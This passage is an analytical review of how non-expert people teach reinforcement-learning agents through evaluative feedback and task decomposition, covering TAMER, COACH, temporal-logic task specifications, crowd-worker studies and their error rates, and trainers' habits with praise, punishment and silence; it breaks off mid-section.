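# Can non-expert people teach AI agents reliably? The mistakes human trainers make in feedback and task decomposition

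## How a person teaches an agent, and what counts as a mistake

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person, the trainer, teaches an agent, such as a robot or a game character, while it acts. The trainer watches and responds, often with just two buttons, one for "good" and one for "bad". Trainers need to recognise good behaviour but do not need to program it, which makes the method attractive for people without technical training. These people make mistakes, though, and counting those mistakes requires a standard for correct feedback. Researchers have a precise standard, but the choices they made in defining it affect how many mistakes they find.

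### Agents, states and policies

At each step, an agent is in some state and takes an available action, which moves it to another state. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Researchers usually describe this set-up as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer adds a reward function, which gives the agent a number after each action, and the agent learns by trial and error which policy collects the most reward over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, which favors policies that collect rewards sooner.

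Many studies of human trainers use a grid world, a small board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) say in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that grid worlds are popular because experiments run quickly and participants need no special knowledge. In *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020) used a five-by-five board with a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. A simulated robot could move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and one of its tasks was to reach the charger without touching the table.

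Suppose the robot is in the middle of the board, with the table in the next cell to the right and the charger in the cell beyond that. The shortest safe route takes four moves and passes either above or below the table. Even this toy problem, with 25 cells and five actions, has 5^25 (about 3 × 10^17) policies in which the action depends only on the robot's current cell.

### What the learner receives

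With evaluative feedback, the trainer judges the action the agent has just taken. The agent receives a single yes or no for that action in that state. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) added 1 to the agent's reward for a yes and subtracted 1 for a no.

With informative advice, the trainer tells the agent which action to take next. One piece of advice carries log₂(n) bits, where n is the number of possible actions. For the five-action robot, "go up" therefore carries about 2.3 bits, while "bad" after a move to the right rules out one action and leaves four. Advice demands more of the trainer, who must know the right move in advance, whereas a trainer who judges moves can wait to see how they turn out.

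In a comparison, the trainer watches two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Users of commercial chatbots do this when they choose between two answers. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that such systems often offer only that choice or a thumbs up or down. From many pairs labelled with the trainer's choice, the learner estimates a reward function that usually scores the preferred behaviour higher. To do this, it needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how people choose.

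A demonstration gives the learner the most information at once. The trainer steers the robot to the charger, and the agent receives the whole sequence of states and actions. It can copy the sequence or infer a reward function from it. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) inferred a reward function by treating each demonstration as the winner of a comparison with random behaviour. Sometimes a person cannot demonstrate the task, because the robot has too many joints to control or the task requires an expert, as flying a helicopter does. Someone who cannot fly a helicopter may still be able to judge whether it is flying well.

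### From a button press to a new policy

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a program that learns to predict the trainer's signal. Its model, Ĥ(s, a), predicts the signal that the trainer would give for action a in state s. After each press, TAMER subtracts the predicted signal from the actual one and shifts the model by a fraction of the difference, called the step size. If the model predicts 0 for every move beside the table, the robot rolls right, and the trainer presses "bad" (−1), a step size of one half lowers the prediction for "right" in that cell to −0.5. The agent always takes the action with the highest prediction, so next time it tries something else. It does not add up future signals, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer weighs the consequences of a move before judging it. The model stays the same when the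 trainer gives no signal, since the trainer may have looked away or left. In fast tasks a press comes too late to match a single action, so TAMER spreads the credit over recent ones. For a simulated car that acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone spread it evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press.

COACH treats the same press as feedback on how the action compares with the agent's current behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They model the signal as an estimate of the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the future reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows that policy. COACH stores no prediction of what the trainer will press, and uses each signal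 f to adjust the policy's parameters θ, which set the probability π(s, a) of each action. The change is Δθ = α · ∇π(s, a) · f / π(s, a), where α is a learning rate and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the action more likely. A positive signal raises the probability of the action just taken, and a negative one lowers it. Dividing by π(s, a) makes the change larger for rare actions, to compensate for how seldom the agent takes them.

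The same praise can change an agent's behavior in opposite directions under the two readings. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using a burst of rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove off because the single reward was weaker than the earlier burst and lowered the predicted value of staying below that of moving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, so the episode illustrates the algorithms but doesn't show how often ordinary trainers run into the problem.

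### Writing the task as a formula

To judge a signal, a researcher needs an exact statement of the task. A reward attached to the robot's current cell cannot express "go to the table and then to the fridge", because the right move depends on where the robot has already been. Wang and colleagues therefore used linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

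- ◇p, "eventually p": p must be true at some point in the future.
- □p, "always p": p must be true at every point in the future.
- p U q, "p until q": p must be true at every step until q becomes true, and q must become true at some point.

The charger task is then ¬table U charger, which means the robot must reach the charger and stay off the table until it does. Neither of the simpler operators is enough alone, because ◇charger allows the robot to drive over the table, and a robot that never moves satisfies □¬table. Formulas also nest, so ◇(table ∧ ◇fridge) means "go to the table and then to the fridge".

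### The ideal signal

Wang and colleagues write Φ for a task and π_Φ for its optimal policy, the one most likely to satisfy the formula. If the agent takes action a_t in state s_t, the ideal signal is

f = 1 if a_t belongs to π_Φ(s_t), and f = 0 otherwise.

A feedback error is a signal of "good" where f = 0 or "bad" where f = 1. When the robot stands beside the table, "up" and "down" both begin a shortest safe route, so both deserve "good". The other three actions deserve "bad". Bignold and colleagues also measured accuracy by comparing each piece of advice with a known optimal policy. The definition is clear and easy to compute, but applying it requires knowing the task, the optimal policy and what the trainer's button presses mean, and the presses alone do not supply these.

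When trainers describe a task in their own words, someone has to translate the description into a logical formula. In one experiment at Brown University, participants described their tasks in English, and Wang and colleagues later wrote the formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). The error rate they report, about one third, therefore depends on those translations, and they state it as "given our LTL translations". Suppose a trainer writes "go to the charger and keep off the table". One translator might choose ¬table U charger (stay off the table until reaching the charger), and another ◇charger ∧ □¬table (reach the charger at some point and never touch the table). Once the robot reaches the charger, the first formula allows any later move, so pressing "bad" when it bumps into the table counts as an error. Under the second formula, the same press is correct. A loose translation often matters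 less than this. Wang and colleagues calculated that a robot following ◇charger and one following ¬table U charger behave almost identically on their board, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1.

**The optimal policy.** The formula ◇charger requires the robot to reach the charger eventually but sets no deadline. Wang's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that wanders all over the house without doing anything wrong, because it may still arrive. To rule this out, Wang and his colleagues gave each operator a small chance of expiring at every step (1 in 100,000 in the grid-world experiments), which makes only the shortest routes optimal. A wasted step barely lowers the robot's chance of success, but a trainer who responds to it with "good" makes an error that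 counts as much as saying "good" when the robot hits the table. Part of any error rate under this definition may therefore reflect trainers' tolerance of detours.

In the ideal signal, "good" means "this action is optimal", but trainers often mean something else. When MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog, the workers tended to praise a safe but roundabout step if the dog had previously behaved badly, and to punish the same step if it had previously done as well or better. Praise for that step is an error by the formal definition, but COACH treats it as accurate information about an improvement. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also describe trainers who use feedback to encourage what the agent should do next. Even a correct judgement can be applied to the wrong action if it arrives late. Wang and colleagues avoided this by making the robot wait for feedback after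 each move, but they allowed no neutral answer, so a trainer who was unsure had to guess.

### Random and consistent errors

A trainer whose finger slips on one button press in ten makes random errors. Every signal has the same chance of being wrong, wherever the robot is. Researchers simulate such a trainer by flipping correct labels with a fixed probability. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts this model to test a learner that receives good-or-bad labels.

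Consistent errors recur in the same situations. Wang and colleagues asked participants to teach a robot to "start at the fridge and stay there", or □fridge. Some participants started the robot elsewhere and praised it for approaching the fridge, and the learner failed. Their feedback was consistent, but it fit a different task, "go to the fridge". It is debatable how far the trainers were to blame. When the robot starts away from the fridge, □fridge is already false and no move can make it true, so the formula gives no reason to prefer one move over another. For that reason, the researchers' simulated trainers always started this task at the fridge.

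Many human errors don't fit either description neatly. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) considers the probability that a trainer picks the wrong one of two behaviours. Errors are random if this probability is the same for every pair, but they cluster if it varies, for instance where two behaviours look alike. Clustered errors can still be inconsistent. A trainer who guesses at random on every close comparison errs in both directions, so the errors don't teach the agent a different task. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) similarly contrasts an unbiased teacher who is noisy on close comparisons with one who gets easy and hard comparisons wrong alike.

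Random errors are also easier to detect than consistent ones. In their taxonomy, Metz and colleagues suggest asking for feedback on the same behaviour several times, which exposes a trainer whose answers vary. A trainer with a consistent misunderstanding would give the same wrong answer each time, so the researcher needs reference cases with known correct answers to catch the error.

### Who the non-experts are

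In this research a non-expert is usually an online crowd worker or a student. Wang describes the intended trainer as a lay person who may have no programming background, cannot give flawless demonstrations, often sends ambiguous signals and has little time. He and his colleagues recruited 20 people for each of their two grid-world studies through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The trainers of the virtual dog came from the same site. Bignold and colleagues recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning.

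The trainers in the early TAMER experiments were more technical. Knox and Stone had nine trainers for Tetris and nineteen for the simulated car, though at least a quarter of each group could not program. The four car trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, which is encouraging, but four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Many learning algorithms have never been tested with non-experts. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites Muslimani and Taylor's review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from preferences, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with human participants other than their own authors. For the rest, the researchers had either simulated any mistakes in the feedback or made them themselves.

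## A study that counted mistakes in both feedback and decomposition

Wang and colleagues tested their algorithm with non-experts in two grid-world studies published in 2020. In the basic-task study, crowd workers taught simple tasks by pressing "good" or "bad" after each move. In the mission study, workers also had to split harder tasks into steps and teach the steps in order. Most workers succeeded, although about a third of the signals were wrong by the researchers' count. How the algorithm uses feedback and how the researchers defined success help explain why both are true.

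### A learner that counts strikes

TAMER and COACH adjust what the agent does in each state. The Brown algorithm instead keeps a list of candidate tasks, written as temporal-logic formulas, and searches for the one the trainer has in mind. It has an exact map and the effect of every action, so it can compute the best policy for each candidate task. It then uses that policy to predict which button an ideal trainer teaching that task would press after any move.

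Training proceeds in rounds, with one task per round:

1. The program builds the candidates from templates. It starts with the four objects on the board. One template turns X into ◇X, so "table" becomes "eventually reach the table". Another turns X into □X, and another joins two formulas with "until".
2. For each possible action, the program counts how many of the leading candidates have that action as a best move. It takes the action whose count is closest to half of the leaders, so that either answer from the trainer goes against about half of them. All candidates are leaders when the round begins.
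3. The trainer presses a button. Every candidate whose ideal trainer would have pressed the other button gets a strike.
4. The candidates with the fewest strikes become the leaders, and the robot moves again.
5. When the trainer ends the round, the program adds the surviving formula to its stock of known formulas. If several candidates are still tied, training continues from a new position, and after ten such restarts the program keeps two of them at random. It then applies the templates to the enlarged stock to produce the next round's candidates.

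On the example board, the table and then the charger lie to the robot's right. Suppose the trainer wants ¬table U charger, and four candidates are in the lead: ◇table, ◇charger, ¬table U charger and □¬table. Moving right is a best move for ◇table and ◇charger, while moving up is a best move for the other two, so either move splits the list in half. If the robot moves up and the trainer presses "good", ◇table and ◇charger each get a strike, leaving ¬table U charger and □¬table in the lead.

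From the new cell, moving right would fit both leading candidates, so feedback on that move couldn't distinguish them. Staying put fits only □¬table, which permits any move that misses the table. If the robot stays put and the trainer presses "bad", ¬table U charger is the only candidate without a strike, and the program has found the task in two presses.

If the trainer had pressed "bad" by mistake on the first move, the target would have picked up a strike, but it would have stayed on the list. The program goes on scoring every candidate, including those that have fallen behind, so the target can regain the lead once its rivals have as many strikes. Only moves on which the target and a rival call for different buttons affect the gap between them. On such a move, a correct press gives the rival a strike and a wrong press gives the target one. With two correct presses for every wrong one,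 the target pulls ahead in the long run, unless the wrong presses keep favoring the same rival. (Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how many errors a simpler version of the method can survive.)

Harder tasks need several rounds. To teach the robot to patrol between the table and the fridge, written □◇(table ∧ ◇fridge), workers most often taught ◇table, then ◇fridge, then ◇(table ∧ ◇fridge), and finally the whole patrol. One template nests ◇fridge inside ◇table, and another puts □ in front of the result. Teaching in steps lets the program choose from a manageable list of formulas at every stage. A wrong press is a feedback error that adds a strike against the target, but later presses can make up for it. If the trainer makes a decomposition error by skipping a step that the templates need, the target never reaches the list, so even correct feedback cannot select it.

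Wang and colleagues first based the templates on the combinations that participants in a pilot study seemed to expect, then changed them heavily so that trainers could build any task in which every part has a temporal operator.

### The two teaching studies

| Study | Task | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tasks | Move around without bumping into the chair | □¬chair |
| Basic tasks | Go to the table | ◇table |
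| Basic tasks | Reach the charger without touching the table first | ¬table U charger |
| Basic tasks | Start at the fridge and stay there | □fridge |
| Missions | Go to the table, then to the charger, and stay | ◇(table ∧ ◇□charger) |
| Missions | Reach the charger without hitting the chair or the table | ¬(chair ∨ table) U charger |
| Missions | Go to the table, then to the fridge | ◇(table ∧ ◇fridge) |
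| Missions | Reach the charger while avoiding the table, then go to the chair | ¬table U (charger ∧ ◇chair) |
| Missions | Patrol between the table and the fridge | □◇(table ∧ ◇fridge) |

In the basic-task study, 20 workers each taught all four basic tasks in random order, for a total of 80 rounds. Workers placed the robot on a cell, watched it move, and pressed "NICE MOVE :)" or "BAD MOVE :(". They could also pick the robot up and put it down elsewhere. They were asked to judge whether the latest action fitted the task, and to stop once the robot seemed to have learned it. In 63 of the 80 rounds (78.75%), the learned formula had a similarity of at least 0.9 to the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Staying at the fridge was the only task that most workers failed to teach.

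In the mission study, each of the 20 workers got three of the five missions, chosen at random. After seeing an example, workers wrote a list of steps in plain English, with the mission as the last step, then taught the steps one at a time. They could revise the list between rounds. The researchers report 59 runs. On every mission, at least 60% of the workers reached a similarity of 0.9, even though more than a third of the decompositions lacked something the program needed. About 90% of sessions reached 0.7. Scores fell as the formulas grew longer.

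Missions had only about 12 workers each on average, and the one that ended at the chair had eight. If five out of eight people succeed, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 31% to 86%. The result is good evidence that ordinary people can teach such missions to this learner, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often they would succeed.

The error count rests on far more data. Of 14,505 signals, 4,739 (32.7%) were wrong. Random button presses would be wrong half the time, so the workers' accuracy was closer to guessing than to perfection. Wang and colleagues call the rate "higher than expected". They report it with the results of the mission study and describe it as covering all training sessions. If that means only the sessions in the mission study, workers gave about 246 signals per mission to teach a robot to visit a table and a fridge.

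### What a similarity of 0.9 means

To compute the similarity score between a learned formula and a target, the researchers generated 20 runs of the robot from each of the 25 cells, following the learned formula's best policy. The score is the share of moves in these 500 runs that an ideal trainer of the target would call good. If the program ended with two formulas, the researchers used the lower score.

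Two randomly generated formulas score 0.16 on average, so 0.9 is far above chance. "Reach the charger" and "reach the fridge" score 0.35, because both objects are on the right side of the board. "Reach the charger without touching the table" and "reach the charger" score 0.98, so a robot might touch the table and still count as a success.

The published score of 0.98 does not quite settle this, because the score depends on which formula is the target. It describes a robot that avoids the table, judged by a trainer who only wants it to reach the charger. The dangerous case is a robot that ignores the table, judged by a trainer who wants it to keep off. Wang and colleagues give no score for that case, but their explanation for the 0.98, that the two formulas "produce nearly the same action in all states", suggests it would also be high.

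A calculation on the example board shows how much the table's position matters. In this calculation, the robot chooses at random between equally good moves, each run ends at the charger, and runs start from the 23 cells without a table or charger. Once the robot hits the table, the task has failed whatever it does next, so later moves count as good.

| Position of the table | Robot avoids it, trainer does not mind | Robot ignores it, trainer minds | Runs in which the careless robot hits it |
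|---|---|---|---|
| Directly left of the charger | 0.96 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Directly above the charger | 0.99 | 0.94 | 16% |

When the table is above the charger, the careless robot passes the 0.9 threshold even though it hits the table in about one run in six. When the table is to the left, the robot hits it in most runs and fails at 0.9, but would pass at 0.7. The score is therefore least reliable on the four tasks that contain a prohibition. On the other five, a robot's score drops quickly if it goes to the wrong place.

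The trouble comes from averaging over moves. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the kind of temporal logic the Brown learner relies on, partly because "never" can't be reduced to a sum of penalties. In the paper's example, an agent can take a sure route to the goal that passes through one bad state, or a gamble that usually avoids bad states but has probability p of trapping the agent in one forever. If the task is to reach the goal without ever entering a bad state, the gamble is better whenever p is below 1, because the sure route always fails.

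To express that task with rewards, we could give the agent 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. The agent then prefers the gamble only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. When p is 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. In the logic, however, a single bad state fails the whole task. The similarity score brings back the averaging that Littman and colleagues designed the logic to avoid.

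Comparing the formulas themselves has the opposite fault. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) divides the number of clauses two formulas share by the number of distinct clauses across both. This gives "reach the charger" and "reach the charger and never touch the table" a score of 0.5, even if the table is rarely in the robot's way. In the paper's study at MIT, 27 people taught a robot to set a dinner table. Each gave two demonstrations and then judged three of the robot's own attempts. The robot then did three test runs per person and never set the table incorrectly, yet the median similarity was 0.83.

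That study provides little evidence about error-prone novices, because its learner treated every judgement as correct and 11 of the 27 participants had some experience with robots or automated systems. But its simple check, counting how many complete runs satisfy the task, would have helped at Brown. A robot that hit the table in 16% of runs would then score 84%, and readers would know that the other 16% were failed runs.

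### Problems with the error rate

Some of the 4,739 errors may come from how the researchers formalized the tasks. They asked workers in the basic-task study to teach "Move all around, but don't bump into the chair", but represented this as □¬chair, which only requires avoiding the chair. A robot that never moves satisfies this formula, so if a worker follows the instruction and presses "bad" because the robot is standing still, the press counts as an error.

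In the mission study, the count also depends on how the researchers translated the workers' steps, and this kind of translation is hard even for specialists. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked 29 researchers who already knew linear temporal logic to turn short English sentences into formulas, and 28% of the answers were wrong. Students on a logic course got 47% wrong. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always". Some wrong answers fitted a different but reasonable reading of the English, so some of the errors came partly from ambiguous sentences. However, the team had chosen questions that earlier students had got wrong, and most of these are harder to translate than a step like "go to the fridge".

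Language models have not solved the problem. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tests them on this job and sorts the errors in their failed translations by type. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true in situations that violated the requirement.

Bad translations could have inflated the 32.7% error rate. If the Brown researchers judged 28% of the signals against a wrong formula, and that formula reversed the verdict on half of them, 14% of all verdicts would be reversed. If workers' mistakes were unrelated to these reversals, a true error rate e would appear as e + 0.14(1 − 2e). Setting this equal to 0.327 gives an e of about 0.26, so workers would still have gotten about one signal in four wrong under this pessimistic assumption.

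The lack of a neutral button also added errors, because half of blind guesses are wrong. Guessing on a fifth of the moves would account for ten percentage points of the error rate. Guessing probably doesn't explain all the errors, since workers would have had to guess on 65% of moves to produce the full 32.7% error rate.

The algorithm may have made the trainer's job harder. It picks moves that divide the leading candidates, and late in a round those candidates may differ only in some detail, such as whether a detour is acceptable. The same people might have made fewer mistakes if most of the robot's moves had been clearly right or wrong.

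In other ways the job was unusually easy. The world was a board of 25 cells, the robot waited for an answer after each move, and the program had the location of every object. A household robot has to recognize the fridge before it can drive there, and the robot may have started its next action by the time its owner reacts. A later trial at Brown used a small home robot running a version of the program that accepts spoken feedback, in a living room divided into a four-by-five grid. The one participant taught it four missions within 35 minutes, despite giving some wrong feedback. That is encouraging, but one person's success in a room with a known layout is weak evidence of how often other people would succeed.

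Wang and colleagues also pool all workers' signals, so the typical worker's error rate is unknown and could well be lower than 32.7%. Workers who make many mistakes may leave several candidates tied and have to give more signals, so their errors count for more in the total. For example, if half of the workers gave 200 signals each with 15% errors, and the other half gave 500 each with 40% errors, the pooled rate would be 33% but the average worker's rate would be 27.5%, and the two groups would need different help.

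The study also doesn't separate random errors from consistent ones, which matters a lot for a learner that counts strikes. Random errors largely cancel out, but consistent ones can put a rival formula ahead of the correct one, as happened when workers praised the robot for approaching the fridge. The 32.7% could be any mixture of the two. The researchers simulated non-expert trainers by giving every signal the same 32.7% chance of being wrong, which amounts to assuming that all of the workers' errors were random.

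## How people use praise, punishment and silence

Studies suggest that some of the errors people make when teaching are systematic. People often praise more than they punish, keep praising progress they have already praised, judge a move by what the learner did before, and leave many moves without a response. These habits recur across trainers, so a learner built on the wrong assumptions can fail in the same way each time. Whether the habits are mistakes depends on what the trainer means by a signal and what the learner's designers assumed it would mean.

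### Encouragement and pointing

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Players could send it a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not all novices.

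The robot used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates the future reward from each action in each state. After each action, the program moves its estimate part of the way (30% in this study) toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The same rule applies to positive and negative rewards.

On average, 69.8% of the players' rewards were positive. The robot's improvement would explain some of this, but most players already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. Players may have been encouraging the robot, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on punishment because it had no visible effect, since a Q-learner doesn't stop or undo an action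 when it receives a −1. We can't turn the 69.8% into an error rate without a count of how many actions deserved praise.

Players also used rewards to show the robot what to do next. They could click on an object to attach a reward to it, although the program ignored which object they chose. For eight players, fewer than half of these rewards were on the object the robot had just used, where they should have been if people were judging past actions. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 players gave positive rewards to the empty bowl or tray while it sat unused on the shelf in front of the robot. There was nothing to praise about an unused object, so the reward could only mean "use this".

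Q-learning cannot represent a reward meant to recommend an object. Suppose the robot has just put the eggs back on the shelf by mistake, and the player clicks on the bowl with a reward of 1 to recommend it. Q-learning credits the reward to the robot's last action, so if all the estimates start at 0, the value of putting the eggs back rises to 0.3.

The researchers had told players to give the robot only feedback, not instructions, so this was an error under the game's rules. But the instructions for clicking on an object said only that the message would be about that object, and players could reasonably take this as permission to suggest the robot's next action. Many noticed that the clicks had no special effect and stopped using them. All but one player still taught the robot to bake the cake. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the misplaced rewards slowed the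 teaching.

### Rewards that pay for going in circles

Praise for progress causes a different problem. Suppose a dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three board, with a house at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden the dog must stay out of. Its owner gives a treat worth +1 for every step toward the house, including the step into it, and a scolding worth −0.5 for every step back. The dog has reached the last path tile before the house.

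If the dog goes into the house, it gets +1 and the lesson ends. If it steps back and then forward again, it gets −0.5 + 1 = +0.5 and returns to where it started, where it can still earn the +1 for going in. With a discount factor γ, walking back and forth forever is worth (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²). This is more than 1 whenever γ is above about 0.82, so a dog that maximizes reward with such a γ never enters the house. At γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 2.1 and going in is worth 1.

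The owner could stop the learner from stepping back and forth to collect rewards by punishing a step back at least as heavily as she rewards a step forward, or by rewarding only the arrival. A learner that treats each signal as a comment on the step it just took needs neither change, because "forward is good, back is bad" already describes the right behavior. TAMER also avoids the problem because it doesn't add up future signals.

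Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), used this board to find out which kind of learner people have in mind. In the first experiment, 39 online workers watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move on the board. The workers responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

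The researchers were especially interested in a six-step loop that goes up the path, down through the garden and back to the start. Four of its moves are correct and two are wrong, so a trainer who praised (+0.5) and scolded (−0.5) accordingly would give the dog a net +1 per lap. The workers' feedback averaged +1.20 per lap. Counting other loops as well, 36 of the 39 workers created at least one with a net positive reward. For the longer loops, the researchers checked this against each worker's answers about what a dog would prefer. Most workers (35 of 39) thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. An earlier report on the same data, Ho, Littman and colleagues' *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), found only one worker whose feedback fitted a reward-maximizing learner.

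Shocks and treats could be seen as incentives, and praise and scolding as messages, so the scale may have mixed two kinds of feedback. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new workers. Half could give only physical responses, such as a rub or a shock, and half could give only verbal ones. Loops appeared in 36 of 40 cases with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

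These workers showed no overall bias toward praise. Their average response was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They had to respond to every move, and each dog appeared only once, so they had little reason to encourage the dogs. The bias in the kitchen game may therefore depend on the setting.

The workers fell into two main groups. Fifteen praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 seem to have judged the tile the dog ended up on, and praised the dog for walking along the path even when it was heading away from the house. Eleven of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so most of them knew where the dog was supposed to go. Ho and colleagues suggest that these workers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and planning to teach the rest later.

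By the formal definition of a feedback error, the second group made many errors. The dog can make ten moves from the four path tiles outside the house. Four lead toward the house, three lead back along the path and three lead into the garden. A trainer who praises every step that stays on the path and punishes every step into the garden wrongly praises the three backward moves. If the dog makes all ten moves equally often, that trainer's error rate is 30%. The closeness to the 32.7% at Brown is a coincidence, but the example shows that a trainer can pay attention throughout and still have a high error rate.

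To test whether people fix the loops once the dog has learned the route, the researchers scripted a dog that improved over several "days", while 37 workers believed they were training it. After two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop, and the workers' feedback still added up to +0.67 on average, with a positive total for 24 of the 37. In a second version with 41 workers and seven perfect days, the average fell to +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. People cut back their rewards slowly and were still praising intermediate steps at the end.

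The strongest test used learners that actually responded to feedback. In three studies of 180 workers each, every worker taught one of six programs for ten days, each of which ended after ten steps or when the learner reached its goal. Four programs maximized reward. The other two used Bayesian inference, giving each possible route a probability based on how well it explained the feedback so far. Two studies featured a dog, and the third a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

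Workers taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only the Bayesian ones consistently learned the whole task. The reward maximizers tended to stay on the path collecting praise, and the programs best at finding reward were generally the hardest to teach. Workers did not cut their praise for intermediate steps any more with the reward maximizers than with the Bayesian learners. In one of the dog studies, they gave slightly larger rewards to programs that planned ahead than to programs that learned by trial and error, though the planners were better at exploiting those rewards.

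Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. I put more weight on the workers' success with the Bayesian learners than on their failure to adapt to the other learners, because the workers had at most 100 moves to work out why the dog kept turning back. Still, a good teacher ought to try something else when a pupil keeps walking in circles. The board was also designed so that sensible praise would create a loop, so the experiments are little help in estimating how often loops would arise in other tasks. Ho and colleagues note that people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create loops too.

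### Praise for doing better than before

The slow decline in rewards fits the idea behind COACH, that people judge a move against what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing a patch of green cells. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green cells, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

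For two rounds, the dog's behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group. In the third round, every worker saw the dog set off on the long route. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave that first step an average score of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The score after bad behavior differed reliably from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above 20.

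These scores only partly match the advantage, which COACH uses feedback to estimate. Suppose crossing the green cells is worth 0, the long route 6 and the short route 10. Setting off on the long route then has an advantage of +6 for a bad dog and −4 for a good one, which matches the direction of the workers' scores. For an alright dog, the advantage is 0, because the dog is only doing what it always does. Yet this dog got the lowest average score, perhaps because the workers had lost patience with a dog that ignored two rounds of feedback. The experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on past behavior than that it follows the advantage formula.

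MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is good teaching. Praise for any improvement gives a poor learner something to aim for, and praise that fades as a habit forms saves the trainer effort. The co-author who trained the wheeled robot used these methods to teach it five behaviors, each in under two minutes. Trainers who teach this way must track how well the learner is doing, which online workers seem able to do. In the scripted-dog experiment by Ho and colleagues, workers rated the dog's ability each day, and their ratings correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average.

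The same feedback misleads a learner that assumes "good" has a fixed meaning. The Brown program would treat early praise for the long route as evidence against the true task, and later punishment for the same step as evidence for it. The feedback looks contradictory, although the trainer has consistently rewarded improvement.

### What silence means

Trainers often give no response, and a learner that uses numerical feedback has to assign that silence a value. *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) points out that the obvious value, 0, doesn't tell the learner whether to change its behavior, because 0 is better than a punishment of −1 and worse than a reward of +1.

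Loftin, Peng and colleagues give a fuller account in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015). In their game, a dog stands in the middle of a field and has to run toward whichever side a rat is coming from. Trainers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classed a session as balanced if the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the wrong ones. In a reward-focused session, the trainer responded to most correct moves but ignored most wrong ones, and in a punishment-focused session the trainer did the reverse.

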